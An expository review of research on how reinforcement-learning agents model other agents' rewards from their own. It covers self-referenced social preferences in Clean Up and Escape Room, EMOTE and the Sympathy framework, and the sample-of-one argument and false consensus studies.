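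Perspective-taking seems to matter less than one might expect. Replacing Ana's prediction with equal probabilities for all of Ben's actions had little effect on total rewards, though it made the gifts larger and lowered a standard measure of equality in Cleanup from 0.80 to 0.69. But that measure is easy to score well on, since ordinary selfish learners scored 0.82 while harvesting almost nothing.

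### Learning one's own reward and applying it to others

A common way to make learning agents cooperate is to give them a social preference, a term in their objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. These agents have usually needed direct access to the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces those rewards with what the agent itself would have earned.

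Ana first learns a model f of her own reward. It takes what she saw, what she did and what she saw next, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the reward she received. She then applies the same model to Ben:

r̂_Ben = f(o_Ben, a_Ben, o′_Ben)

Here o_Ben and o′_Ben are Ben's observations before and after his action a_Ben. During training, every agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. Each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so an apple directly ahead looks the same whoever is facing it. This removes the need for a hand-made swap, but giving Ana access to Ben's observations is a strong assumption. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

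An agent that settles into cleaning may stop seeing apple rewards and forget how to recognise them. To prevent this, it stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them.

A single reward says little about who is doing well, so Ana keeps a running total for each agent, in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_Ben(t) = γλ · e_Ben(t − 1) + r̂_Ben(t)

The factor λ makes the total fade faster than the discount factor γ would by itself. The total has a blind spot, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow beside it. An optional look-ahead adds what Ana would expect to earn from Ben's position:

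x_Ben = e_Ben + w · γ · V_Ana(o′_Ben), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

An agent that earned a steady reward of r per step would have a running total of r/(1 − γλ) and a value of r/(1 − γ). Multiplying the value by w puts it on the same scale as the running total.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.95, so w = 0.2. Ana has just eaten an apple and Ben has just cleaned, so their running totals are 1 and 0. Her value function gives 6 for her own position and 10 for his. With the look-ahead, her total is 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 6 = 2.19 and his is 0.2 × 0.99 × 10 = 1.98, so her lead falls from 1 to 0.21.

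Mohamed and colleagues use these totals in three existing social preferences. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average total rises. An agent with a social value orientation weighs its own total against that average in a fixed ratio. An inequity-averse agent is penalized both for being behind the others and for being ahead of them, usually at different rates.

The estimate can affect learning in two places. All the agents learn with PPO, which, like A3C, reinforces an action if the outcome is better than the agent's value function predicted. Self-Referenced Reward (SRR) adds the social term to Ana's reward, so it changes both her predictions and what counts as a good outcome for her.

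Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves her reward and her value function alone and changes only how strongly each of her actions is reinforced. For every step that Ben takes, Ana calculates how much better it went than she would have predicted:

r̂_Ben + γ V_Ana(o′_Ben) − V_Ana(o_Ben)

Ana combines this with the same quantity for later steps. If she is benevolent, she averages the results for all the other agents and adds that average to the score of her own action at that moment. If Ben's prospects improve whenever she cleans, she becomes more likely to clean.

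SRA suits benevolent agents better than inequity-averse ones. Under SRA, an inequity-averse agent gives more weight to the others' scores when it is ahead, but it has no reason to give up its lead because SRA, unlike SRR, doesn't penalize being ahead.

### Escape Room and Commons Harvest

In Escape Room, each agent chooses at each step between staying put, pulling a lever and standing at a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull at once, and each agent standing at it then earns 10 points. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door.

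Plain PPO agents, which had no social preference, averaged about zero. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards reached 17. Benevolent SRA agents averaged 15.7, and inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead reached 17 in every run.

Benevolent SRR agents without the look-ahead earned no reward, because an agent that never gets through the door never receives the reward and so cannot recognise it when another agent gets through. SRA averages over all the other agents, so each action matters less as the group grows. With twelve agents, benevolent SRA also earned no reward.

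In every successful group of five, the same three agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, which made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. With this record, the worst-off inequity-averse SRR agent gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents had learned to share the lever-pulling but not to take turns. Each pulled the lever on about 35% of first steps, apparently independently, so exactly three pulled together only 18% of the time.

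Commons Harvest tests restraint, because the apples that its seven agents eat grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Plain agents stripped the apple patches early and collected 211 points in total. Benevolent SRA agents collected 416, but benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected 657.

This is the weakest of the three results for self-reference. A control agent that only rescaled its own reward and ignored everyone else collected 302 points. Its 95% interval overlaps with that of benevolent SRA, so part of benevolent SRA's gain over plain agents may not come from concern for others. The poorest agent got 31 points under the control, compared with 8.5 under benevolent SRA. The total was larger under the true rewards, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 points.

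Mohamed and colleagues think the reward model was least accurate here. It relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point penalty dominated its training.

### Total harvest and equality in Clean Up

Their version of Clean Up has five agents and the same rules as the Cleanup game that LASE played. It is the clearest example of how a large total return can hide an unequal split. The table gives averages over eight runs. Nash welfare is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it falls sharply if any agent gets very little. If five agents collect 300 apples each, Nash welfare is 300. If four collect 375 each and the fifth collects none, the total is the same but Nash welfare is about 114.

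| Social preference | Source and use of the others' rewards | Total apples | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Plain PPO | 248 | 5.4 | 37.0 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Benevolence | SRR | 1,512 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| Benevolence | SRA | 1,286 | 83.1 | 214.4 |
| Social value orientation | True rewards | 1,405 | 5.3 | 64.6 |
| Social value orientation | SRA | 1,205 | 83.7 | 209.6 |
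| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 95.9 | 178.1 |
| Inequity aversion | SRA | 590 | 39.5 | 101.6 |
| Inequity aversion | SRR with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 269.9 |

Benevolent agents with the true rewards harvested the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest agents doing 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead harvested about 12% less and shared the harvest almost equally. Their two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

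This equality depends on the agents' social preference and on where the estimate enters learning, not just on self-reference. Benevolent SRR agents used the same kind of estimate and still left an agent with nothing.

Inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with the true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the running total explains this, because it makes an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning. With the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak penalty.

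The look-ahead corrects this misjudgement, but in this comparison only the self-referenced agents had it, and it roughly doubled their harvest. Without it they would probably have done worse than the agents with the true rewards, so much of their lead with five agents seems to come from the look-ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, because with seven agents inequity-averse SRR collected 1,069 apples without the look-ahead, against 345 with the true rewards. But those two groups had different penalties after tuning, so the cause remains unclear.

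### When agents see only part of the map

Every agent in these experiments could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window around itself and retrained everything. In Clean Up, benevolent SRA agents still collected about 1,280 apples, while inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead collected none.

The look-ahead lowered the harvest, not errors in the reward estimates. The estimates' correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, because eating an apple happens right next to the agent and is easy to see in a small window. Removing the look-ahead brought the harvest back up to 111 apples, and adding it to inequity-averse agents that had the true rewards reduced their harvest from 573 apples to none.

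Ana only needs to see Ben and the apple to recognise that he has just been rewarded for eating it, but to estimate the value of his position she needs to know how dirty the river is, where the other apples are and who is heading for them. Much of that is now outside his window. His window may also show a part of the map where she has rarely been, so her value function has had little training there. If it underestimates his prospects, she believes that she is far ahead of him. If she is inequity-averse, she then receives a penalty for a lead that doesn't exist, and she can reduce that penalty by not eating.

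SRA applies the same value function to the same windows but is less sensitive to that function's errors. Its score for Ben depends mainly on the change in value from one step to the next, so if Ana undervalues his whole neighbourhood by a constant amount, most of the error cancels. The remaining errors add noise to the credit her actions receive.

Agents did somewhat better when they could remember earlier observations. Inequity-averse SRR with the look-ahead recovered to about 400 apples, and benevolent SRA rose to 1,725.

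### When an apple is worth more to some agents

In all of these games, every agent earned the same reward for the same event. In another Clean Up experiment, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the other three. The three agents therefore estimated the rewards of the other two at half their true value, while those two estimated the rewards of the three at double. Mohamed and colleagues kept the social preference settings chosen for equal values.

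The agents still cooperated, and their total returns were similar to those of agents that saw the true rewards. They also still divided the returns more equally. The poorest agent received 101 points with benevolent SRA, compared with 1 with the true rewards. Under inequity aversion, it received 224 points with SRR and the look-ahead, compared with 117 with the true rewards.

This is good evidence that agents can misjudge each other's rewards by a factor of two and still cooperate. It doesn't show that projection is harmless, because even the agents that could see the true values hardly used them. In every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and finished with about twice the return. Self-referenced agents therefore lost nothing by being unable to see the difference in values.

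How Ana should take Ben's rewards into account depends on her social preference. Suppose that an apple is worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Ana, and that she knows this. If she is benevolent, she should clean and let him eat, because each apple is worth more to him. If she is averse to inequality, she should want him to eat half as many apples as she does, so that their rewards are equal. If she instead judged his rewards by her own, she would wrongly value his apples the same as hers and do neither.

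The experiment also changed only the size of a reward, so everyone still wanted apples. Bussmann and colleagues had raised a harder case, in which one person finds a food delicious and another finds it disgusting. An agent that judged by its own taste would then get the sign of the other's reward wrong, and its attempts to help would do harm.

Testing whether projection misleads agents that act on values first requires agents that behave differently when they can see those values. Mohamed and colleagues suggest inequity aversion that uses the true rewards and strongly penalizes an agent for having more reward than others. In Clean Up, that combination made agents stop eating, so the test may need either the look-ahead as well or a different game.

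## What if the other agent wants different things in a similar way?

Ana can use her own values to learn about Ben even if his tastes are the opposite of hers. If he goes after mushrooms the way she goes after berries, she can take a scene from his position, put berries where the mushrooms are, and evaluate it with her own value function.

EMOTE's mapping φ makes this kind of substitution. Senadeera and colleagues published the system as a preprint in 2023 and at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

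### Swapping the colours

In the preprint's example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. A red pellet lies to Agent 2's left and a green one lies below it, so Agent 2 moves left. Agent 1 would move down from the same square, so its value function predicts the wrong move for Agent 2. If a program swaps the pellets' colours before giving the scene to Agent 1's value function, left becomes the best action, which matches Agent 2's move.

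The swapped scene also provides an estimate of Agent 2's rewards. Suppose a green pellet earns Agent 1 10 points, walking is free, γ is 0.9 and the red pellet is two steps away. After the swap, Agent 1's value function gives the first step left a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second a value of 10. EMOTE gets the reward for each step by subtracting the discounted value of the best action that follows:

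R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

The first step gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the second gives 10 − 0 = 10. Agent 1 concludes that a red pellet is worth 10 points to Agent 2.

The figure of 10 comes from Agent 1's own rewards and the assumption that the agents care equally about corresponding things. Agent 2's moves don't reveal it, since Agent 2 would take the same two steps for 5 points or for 500. Senadeera and colleagues present it as an advantage that EMOTE infers a unique reward function, but that function is unique only for a given substitution. Two substitutions that predict the same moves can imply different rewards.

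They call a transformed scene s_e an empathetic state if the learner's best action in it is the action a_i that the other agent took in the original scene:

argmax Q_learn(s_e, a′) = a_i

The preprint defines some of a scene's features, such as its pellets or walls, as analogous if replacing them with other features produces an empathetic state. It defines the degree of analogy between two agents as the fraction of all features that are analogous. Senadeera and colleagues rate their games as having a high, moderate or lower degree of analogy but do not calculate the fraction.

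These definitions mention only actions. The published paper also requires that, for every feature one agent values, there is a feature the other values to a similar degree. EMOTE needs this stronger condition to infer matching rewards from matching actions.

### Learning the substitution

EMOTE does not know in advance which colours to swap. A neural network called the Imagination Network takes the scene s_i as the other agent sees it and outputs a new scene s_e. A copy of the learner's value function then gives each action in s_e a value, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the values into probabilities. Training leaves the copy alone and adjusts the Imagination Network to reduce

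(1 − δ) · [−log π_learn(a_i | s_e)] + δ · ‖s_i − s_e‖₁

The first term is small when the learner would probably have made the observed move in the new scene. The second adds up the differences between the two scenes. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second term counts.

If δ is 1, the network copies the scene, and the learner attributes its own rewards to the other agent, as Empathic DQN does. If δ is 0, the network can output any scene that produces the right move.

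Suppose Agent 1's value function gives "left" a probability of 0.05 in the original scene and 0.9 after the swap. Suppose also that the second term measures the share of cells that change in a 5 × 5 view, which is 2/25 = 0.08 for the swap. With δ = 0.9, leaving the scene alone gives a loss of 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.30, and swapping the colours gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.083. The swap remains the better choice until δ reaches about 0.97.

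Senadeera and colleagues found that high values of δ worked best, partly because they led the network to reproduce walls and floors. In one experiment they kept δ at 1 until the network could copy scenes accurately, and only then let it start changing them.

In this example, though, the network could get a lower loss than the full swap gives by turning the red pellet green and leaving the other pellet as it is, which alters only one cell. If the new green pellet is the nearer of the two, "left" might get a probability of 0.7, for a total loss of 0.036 + 0.036 = 0.072. From this scene alone, EMOTE would infer that Agent 2 likes both colours. It can correct this mistake only from other scenes, in which Agent 2 walks past a green pellet.

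The trained networks mostly got this right. They replaced the other agent's pellets with the learner's, and the learner's pellets with bare floor, which implies that the other agent doesn't care about the learner's pellets.

### The Sympathy framework

EMOTE estimates what another agent wants but gives the learner no reason to act on it. For that, its designers put it inside the Sympathy framework, which Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had built to make a learner considerate. The framework trains the learner on a mixture of its own reward and the other agent's estimated reward:

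R_symp = β · R_self + (1 − β) · R̂_other

The framework sets its selfishness parameter β by comparing the two agents' prospects after each of the learner's moves, whereas Empathic DQN keeps β fixed. If the prospects are equally good, β is 0.5. If the other agent's are much better, β rises towards 1 and the learner looks after itself, and if they are much worse, β falls towards 0. In a small Pac-Man game with the learner as Pacman, β averaged 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got Pacman killed.

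The original framework estimated the other agent's rewards with a separate network, then rescaled them so that their absolute values had the same sum as the learner's. Some of the estimates were strange. The ghost chased Pacman 80% of the time, yet its estimated rewards were +28 for a kill and −257 for every step.

In a game where only the learner could open a door for the other agent, the estimated reward for the open door was +10.8 in one layout and −2.3 in another. Some of this gap may arise because the open door was counted only at the moment it opened in the first layout, but for as long as it stayed open in the second.

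The research plan *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022) proposed mapping the other agent's goals back onto the learner's own. EMOTE does this instead of using the separate network. Its estimates come from the learner's value function, so they are already on roughly the learner's scale.

### Two games of helping and two of harming

In all four games, the learner's task is to collect its own pellets. In Assistive 1, a closed door separates the other agent from its pellets. In Assistive 2, only one of the other agent's pellets is behind the door. The learner can open the door by stepping on a button, but it loses a point for doing so and gets no benefit.

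In the adversarial games, the other agent can harm the learner, which ends the game. If the learner steps on a button, the roles reverse for a limited time, and the learner earns points for harming the other agent. In Adversarial 1, both agents collect pellets. In Adversarial 2, the other agent's only goal is to harm the learner.

Senadeera and colleagues tested two versions of EMOTE, one that transforms the scene cell by cell and one that transforms the whole view at once. They compared both with a selfish learner, the original Sympathy framework and a hand-coded substitution. The substitution swaps the colours of the two agents' pellets and hides the button, which the other agent can't use. According to the preprint, it also reverses the button's status in the adversarial games. The table gives rates from the published paper, with margins of up to ±0.15.

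| Game | Measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-coded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive 1 | Door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 1 | Learner won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2 | Door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assistive 2 | Learner won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1 | Other agent harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
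| Adversarial 1 | Learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2 | Other agent harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial 2 | Learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE had little room to improve on the Sympathy framework in Assistive 1, where the framework already opened the door almost every time. In Assistive 2, EMOTE opened the door more than twice as often as the framework, but still failed to open it in about 60% of games. It harmed the other agent less often than the framework did in Adversarial 1, and about as often in Adversarial 2. It also won more often than the framework in both adversarial games, although it won far less often than the selfish learner in Adversarial 2.

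The estimated rewards were more consistent too. EMOTE estimated similar rewards for the other agent in both assistive layouts, and in the adversarial games it estimated a very negative reward for the other agent being harmed. The Sympathy framework did not estimate such a negative reward for harm in Adversarial 1.

The hand-coded substitution did the least harm in both adversarial games, so EMOTE had not fully learned what its designers knew. But in Assistive 2, the learner opened the door only half as often with the hand-coded substitution as with EMOTE. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that this is because the hand-coded substitution turned the learner's pellets into the other agent's pellets, whereas EMOTE turned them into floor. The learner had much more experience of floor, so it estimated the value of those states better. If so, EMOTE did better in this game because the learner could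 evaluate its substitutions more easily, and the result doesn't show that they were closer to what the other agent wanted.

### Does a good fit show that the agents are alike?

Suppose the other agent walks in circles for no reason, and δ is 0. The Imagination Network could learn four stock scenes, each with a green pellet left, right, above or below the agent, and output whichever one matches the agent's next step. Every prediction would be right, but the learner would wrongly conclude that the other agent was always about to eat a pellet it wanted.

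The minimal-change term heavily penalizes using a stock scene, because that replaces the walls, the floor and everything else in view. The term doesn't rule out small changes that happen to produce the right move.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, faced this problem when they looked for the smallest change to an Atari game's screen that would make a trained agent choose a different action. They warn that a change too small for a person to see can be enough, so their system generates screens from a compressed representation of the agent's experience to keep them realistic. It helped non-experts tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own ship. EMOTE's loss, by contrast, doesn't require the new scene to be one that could occur in the game.

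The term also measures the size of each change and ignores whether the changes follow a rule. "Swap red and green" is a single rule, but it alters ten cells in a scene with ten pellets. Altering one convenient cell in each scene, of a different kind each time, makes the term smaller but reveals nothing general about the other agent.

Research on translating between sets of images gives a reason to care about the rule. A program can learn to turn handbags into matching shoes without seeing any matched pairs, even though turning striped bags into checked shoes and checked bags into striped ones would satisfy the same constraints. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) argues that the meaningful mapping is usually the simplest one, defined as the one that needs the fewest network layers. More examples alone don't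 resolve the ambiguity, as *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) points out. EMOTE has more information, since it sees which action followed each scene, but it could still benefit from a penalty on complicated rules.

One of EMOTE's substitutions shows the danger. In Assistive 2, the Imagination Network sometimes replaced the button with one of the learner's pellets. The other agent had no use for the button and walked towards it only because it was in front of the door. The substitution changed little and predicted the agent's route, but it did so by treating the button as something the agent wanted.

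The adversarial games provide better evidence of a real correspondence. The scene represents the button's status as 0 if the other agent can harm the learner and 1 if the learner can harm the other agent, so the learner flees at 0 and the other agent flees at 1. In Adversarial 1, both versions of EMOTE learned to reverse the number. The cell-by-cell version turned 0 into 0.76 and 1 into 0.24 on average, and the whole-view version gave almost the same figures.

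The averages were closer to a full reversal in Adversarial 2, although the cell-by-cell version's average varied widely, with a margin of 0.32. The minimal-change term doesn't penalise leaving the number unchanged, so the other agent's behaviour must have driven the reversal. The reversal is also a single rule that makes sense in both directions.

None of the four games includes an agent whose goals have no counterpart among the learner's. Such an agent would be a useful control, because if EMOTE fitted its moves just as well, a good fit would not be evidence of an analogy. Predicting moves in new scenes would be a harder test, but a model can pass statistical tests of its predictions and still assign the wrong rewards, as with the button.

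### What EMOTE needs from the other agent

EMOTE assumes the other agent follows a fixed policy. If Ben changes his habits because Ana has started opening doors for him, a substitution she learned from his old habits may no longer work. Both agents must also have the same possible states and actions. The learner needs a record of what the other agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Senadeera and colleagues compare this to robots that share their sensor data, but a person or a rival is unlikely to provide such a record.

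Each additional agent needs its own Imagination Network. In a game with two other agents, the whole-view version of EMOTE ate an average of 1.75 of one agent's pellets and 1.08 of the other's, compared with 2.38 and 1.66 for a selfish learner. An older inverse reinforcement learning method, which doesn't use the learner's own values, did nearly as well, at 1.90 and 1.26. Training can also be unstable because the two terms of the loss conflict and cannot both reach zero.

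The learner's own experience also limits which goals it can infer. If the other agent has more varied goals than the learner, several of them have to be matched to the same learner goal. If the learner collects objects and the other agent explores, the learner may have no matching goal at all. Senadeera expected this to matter with people, who probably care about many things that a robot's reward function leaves out.

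*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) presents a newer method that loosens this limit by changing the self-model instead of the scene. The method starts with the networks of an agent trained on one task and adjusts them to predict what happens around another agent, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. It can therefore learn a value for something the original agent never wanted. It also needs no record of the other agent's actions, because it infers them from changes in the scene.

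In Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, the original agent had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. The agent it observed was heading for the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the adjusted model played the edge game far better than a random walk and almost as well as the observed agent. Kuhn and colleagues compared it only with those two, so the result doesn't show how much the original agent's experience helped. They also chose an original agent similar in structure to the observed one, and haven't tested how quickly the method gets worse as the two become less alike.

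## Why would one's own goals be evidence about another's?

In most of the work on self-models described so far, designers had made the agents fairly similar to each other. In other settings, an agent needs some reason to think that it resembles the others. One reason is statistical, since the agent belongs to the population it is trying to learn about. Another is that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about how it chooses, and the observer already has its own way of choosing to use as a model.

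### A sample of one

Suppose Ana arrives in a forest where every forager likes either berries or nuts, and she doesn't know how common each taste is. She likes berries. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a person in her position should expect most others to share her taste. By the same reasoning, someone who draws a blue chip from an urn with an unknown mix of blue and red chips should conclude that the urn probably holds more blue chips than red.

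Let θ be the share of foragers who like berries. Before Ana takes her own taste into account, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and she expects a share of 1/2. If the share is θ, the probability that she herself likes berries is also θ. By Bayes' rule, learning that she does multiplies the probability density of each value by θ. The new density is 2θ, where the 2 makes the total equal one, and the expected share is

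∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3

With mushrooms as a third taste, suppose every way of dividing the foragers among the three is equally likely. The share who like berries then has the density 2(1 − θ), which has a mean of 1/3. Multiplying by θ and rescaling gives 6θ(1 − θ), so the expected share is

∫₀¹ θ · 6θ(1 − θ) dθ = 1/2

Nuts and mushrooms get 1/4 each. In general, if there are K possible goals and k of the n foragers Ana knows about, herself included, like berries, she should expect (k + 1)/(n + K) of other foragers to like berries. Krueger and Clement (1994) give the rule for two goals in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. The first observation matters most. With two goals, it raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second forager who likes berries raises it only to 3/4.

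These figures depend on how little Ana knew beforehand. If she already knew that the share was either 40% or 60%, considering her own taste would raise her estimate from 50% to only 52%. In the original forest, she knows that each forager has a one-in-three chance of having each taste, so she learns nothing about Ben's taste from her own. Self Other-Modeling therefore correctly starts with equal weights in games where chance sets the goals this way.

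The argument can also be made without a prior. If 70% of foragers like berries and 30% like nuts, two foragers picked at random share a taste with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With two tastes, this probability is never below 1/2, so foragers who all guess that the next one is like themselves will, on average, do at least as well as if they tossed a coin. But the berry lovers are right 70% of the time and the nut lovers only 30%, and a nut lover who knows only their own taste can't tell whether it is the more common one.

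Even when Ana's taste is good evidence, a little observation should outweigh it. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that Ben wants berries and 1/4 for each of the other foods, then sees him take the same path towards the nut trees as in the original forest. Her probability that he wants nuts rises to 0.73, compared with 0.80 when she started from equal weights. After a second such walk, it is 0.96, compared with 0.97 from equal weights.

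### When the other agent is not another draw

The derivation treats Ana and Ben as two draws from one large population. It requires exchangeability, which means that the probability of any pattern of goals depends only on how many foragers have each goal, not on which foragers have them. This must hold for groups of any size.

The condition fails when agents have fixed roles. If Ben is a guard, it is quite likely that Ana wants berries and Ben wants to keep her away from them, and very unlikely that the reverse is true. For example, in one of the games used to test EMOTE, the other agent's only goal was to harm the learner, so the learner's own liking for pellets was no evidence that the other agent liked them.

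A designer can also make the inference that others share one's goal fail by deliberately giving agents different goals. Suppose the designer wants a mixed basket and tosses a coin each morning to decide which of two foragers, Ana and Ben, gathers berries and which gathers nuts. Ana and Ben are interchangeable as a pair, since each is equally likely to get the berries. Yet if Ana has berries, the probability that Ben has them too is 0, not 2/3. The rule that any two foragers get different goals can't extend to a larger group, because with only two goals, at least two of any three foragers would have to share one.

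Agents that start out alike may also come to behave differently. In Clean Up, agents with the same reward function and learning algorithm split into eaters and cleaners, so an eater's behavior became a poor predictor of a cleaner's next action.

Ana may not know whether Ben comes from a population like hers. If she thinks there is an even chance that he does, and that otherwise her taste is irrelevant to his, she should assign a probability of 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42 to Ben preferring berries.

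### Why behaviour needs an assumption

The sample-of-one argument concerns what Ben wants before Ana has watched him. Once she starts watching, she has a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly has to work out which pair produced it.

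The usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning arises even if Ben plans well. If he might plan badly, it becomes much worse, and any reward function at all is compatible with his behaviour. Suppose he always walks to the nut trees. At least four explanations fit:

- He likes nuts and is good at getting them.
- He dislikes nuts and consistently does the opposite of what would serve him.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these walks whatever his reward function is.
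- He gets a reward for each step simply because it is the step he takes.

Watching Ben in more forests doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to match everything he does there. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among hypotheses that fit the data, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. The second explanation adds a minus sign to each of these in the first, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The third and fourth need little more than a copy of Ben's policy, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account probably takes a longer program because it must specify the exact size of each of his biases, but this is a conjecture. The whole comparison also assumes a reasonable choice of programming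 language.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help Ben. If his planner could be anything, then whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits Ben's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

In terms of probability, the missing quantity is P(p), the prior over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

To work out how likely Ben's policy π would be if his reward function were R, Ana needs an assumption about his planner, the method he uses to turn a reward function into a policy. A self-model assigns probability 1 to Ben's planner being the same as hers. If Ben walks towards nuts, Ana can then rule out that he dislikes them, because she doesn't walk towards food she dislikes.

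Ana could also fill the gap with other assumptions, such as that Ben plans perfectly, or that he plans like a typical forager in a book she has read. Each assumption would give her a definite answer, so getting a definite answer is not evidence that she chose the right assumption.

Suppose most of the nuts grow at the dark end of the wood. Ana would take the sunny path one morning in ten if she wanted nuts, and five in ten if she wanted mushrooms. Ben wants nuts but is afraid of the dark, so he always takes the sunny path and finds the few nuts that grow there. If Ana sees only which path he takes and assumes he chooses as she would, each morning multiplies her odds that he wants mushrooms rather than nuts by five. Starting from even odds, she reaches 125 to 1 after three mornings, and watching him longer makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

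The self-model has one advantage over an arbitrary assumption because the statistical argument applies to planners as well as goals. Ana's planner is a sample of one from the planners in the population. If evolution, upbringing or the same training algorithm produced both foragers, she has some reason to expect Ben's planner to be similar. But this again requires exchangeability, now of planners as well as goals.

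Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and that their judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals and rationality that nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Agreement also wouldn't prove the assumptions right, because people could all be making the same mistake.

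### The false consensus effect

People treat their own choices as evidence about others. In a classic study, *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still get their course credit. After deciding, they estimated what percentage of others would agree. The 60% who agreed gave an average estimate of 62%, while those who refused gave an average of 33%.

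The effect appeared in a questionnaire as well as with odd requests. On 32 of the 34 usable items, which covered traits, tastes, problems and expectations, students who placed themselves in a category estimated it to be more common than other students did. Many of these differences were small, however, and the items about everyday activities such as watching television showed no significant effect.

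Ross and colleagues also asked the students to rate the personality of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. The students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. Those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. So people may attribute an action to someone's character mainly when they wouldn't do it themselves.

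Ross and colleagues regarded the difference in estimates as a bias, but Dawes replied that it could be sound reasoning. For someone with no other information, the rule for two options gives 67% after agreeing and 33% after refusing, which is close to what the students said. Because each student knew their own decision, they didn't all have the same evidence and had no reason to give the same estimate.

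Krueger and Clement tested this defence by giving people more information about others. If people treat themselves as one observation among others, the effect should shrink as they learn more.

In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting 1, then 3, then 20 randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. After 20 such strangers, one's own choice should change the estimate of how many people would agree by less than 5 percentage points. Students who would have worn the sign started out about 20 points above those who wouldn't, and after 20 strangers they were still 15 points above them. Both groups also learned too little from the strangers, estimating 67% and 52% respectively after all 20, when the rule gives about 95%.

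Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn. After one blue chip, three-quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, although the correct answer was two-thirds. This is fairly strong evidence against Dawes's account of how people think, rather than how they ought to think. If people were reasoning statistically, those who ignored a single chip would presumably also ignore a single person, yet their own choice had a large effect.

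Krueger and Clement also compared how much weight people give to their own answer and to somebody else's. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then learned the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. The two answers should have counted equally in the students' final estimates of how many people would agree, but their own answer made a difference of 21 points and the other student's a difference of 9.5. The students expected the other person to project about as much as they did themselves, but they didn't correct their own estimates to match.

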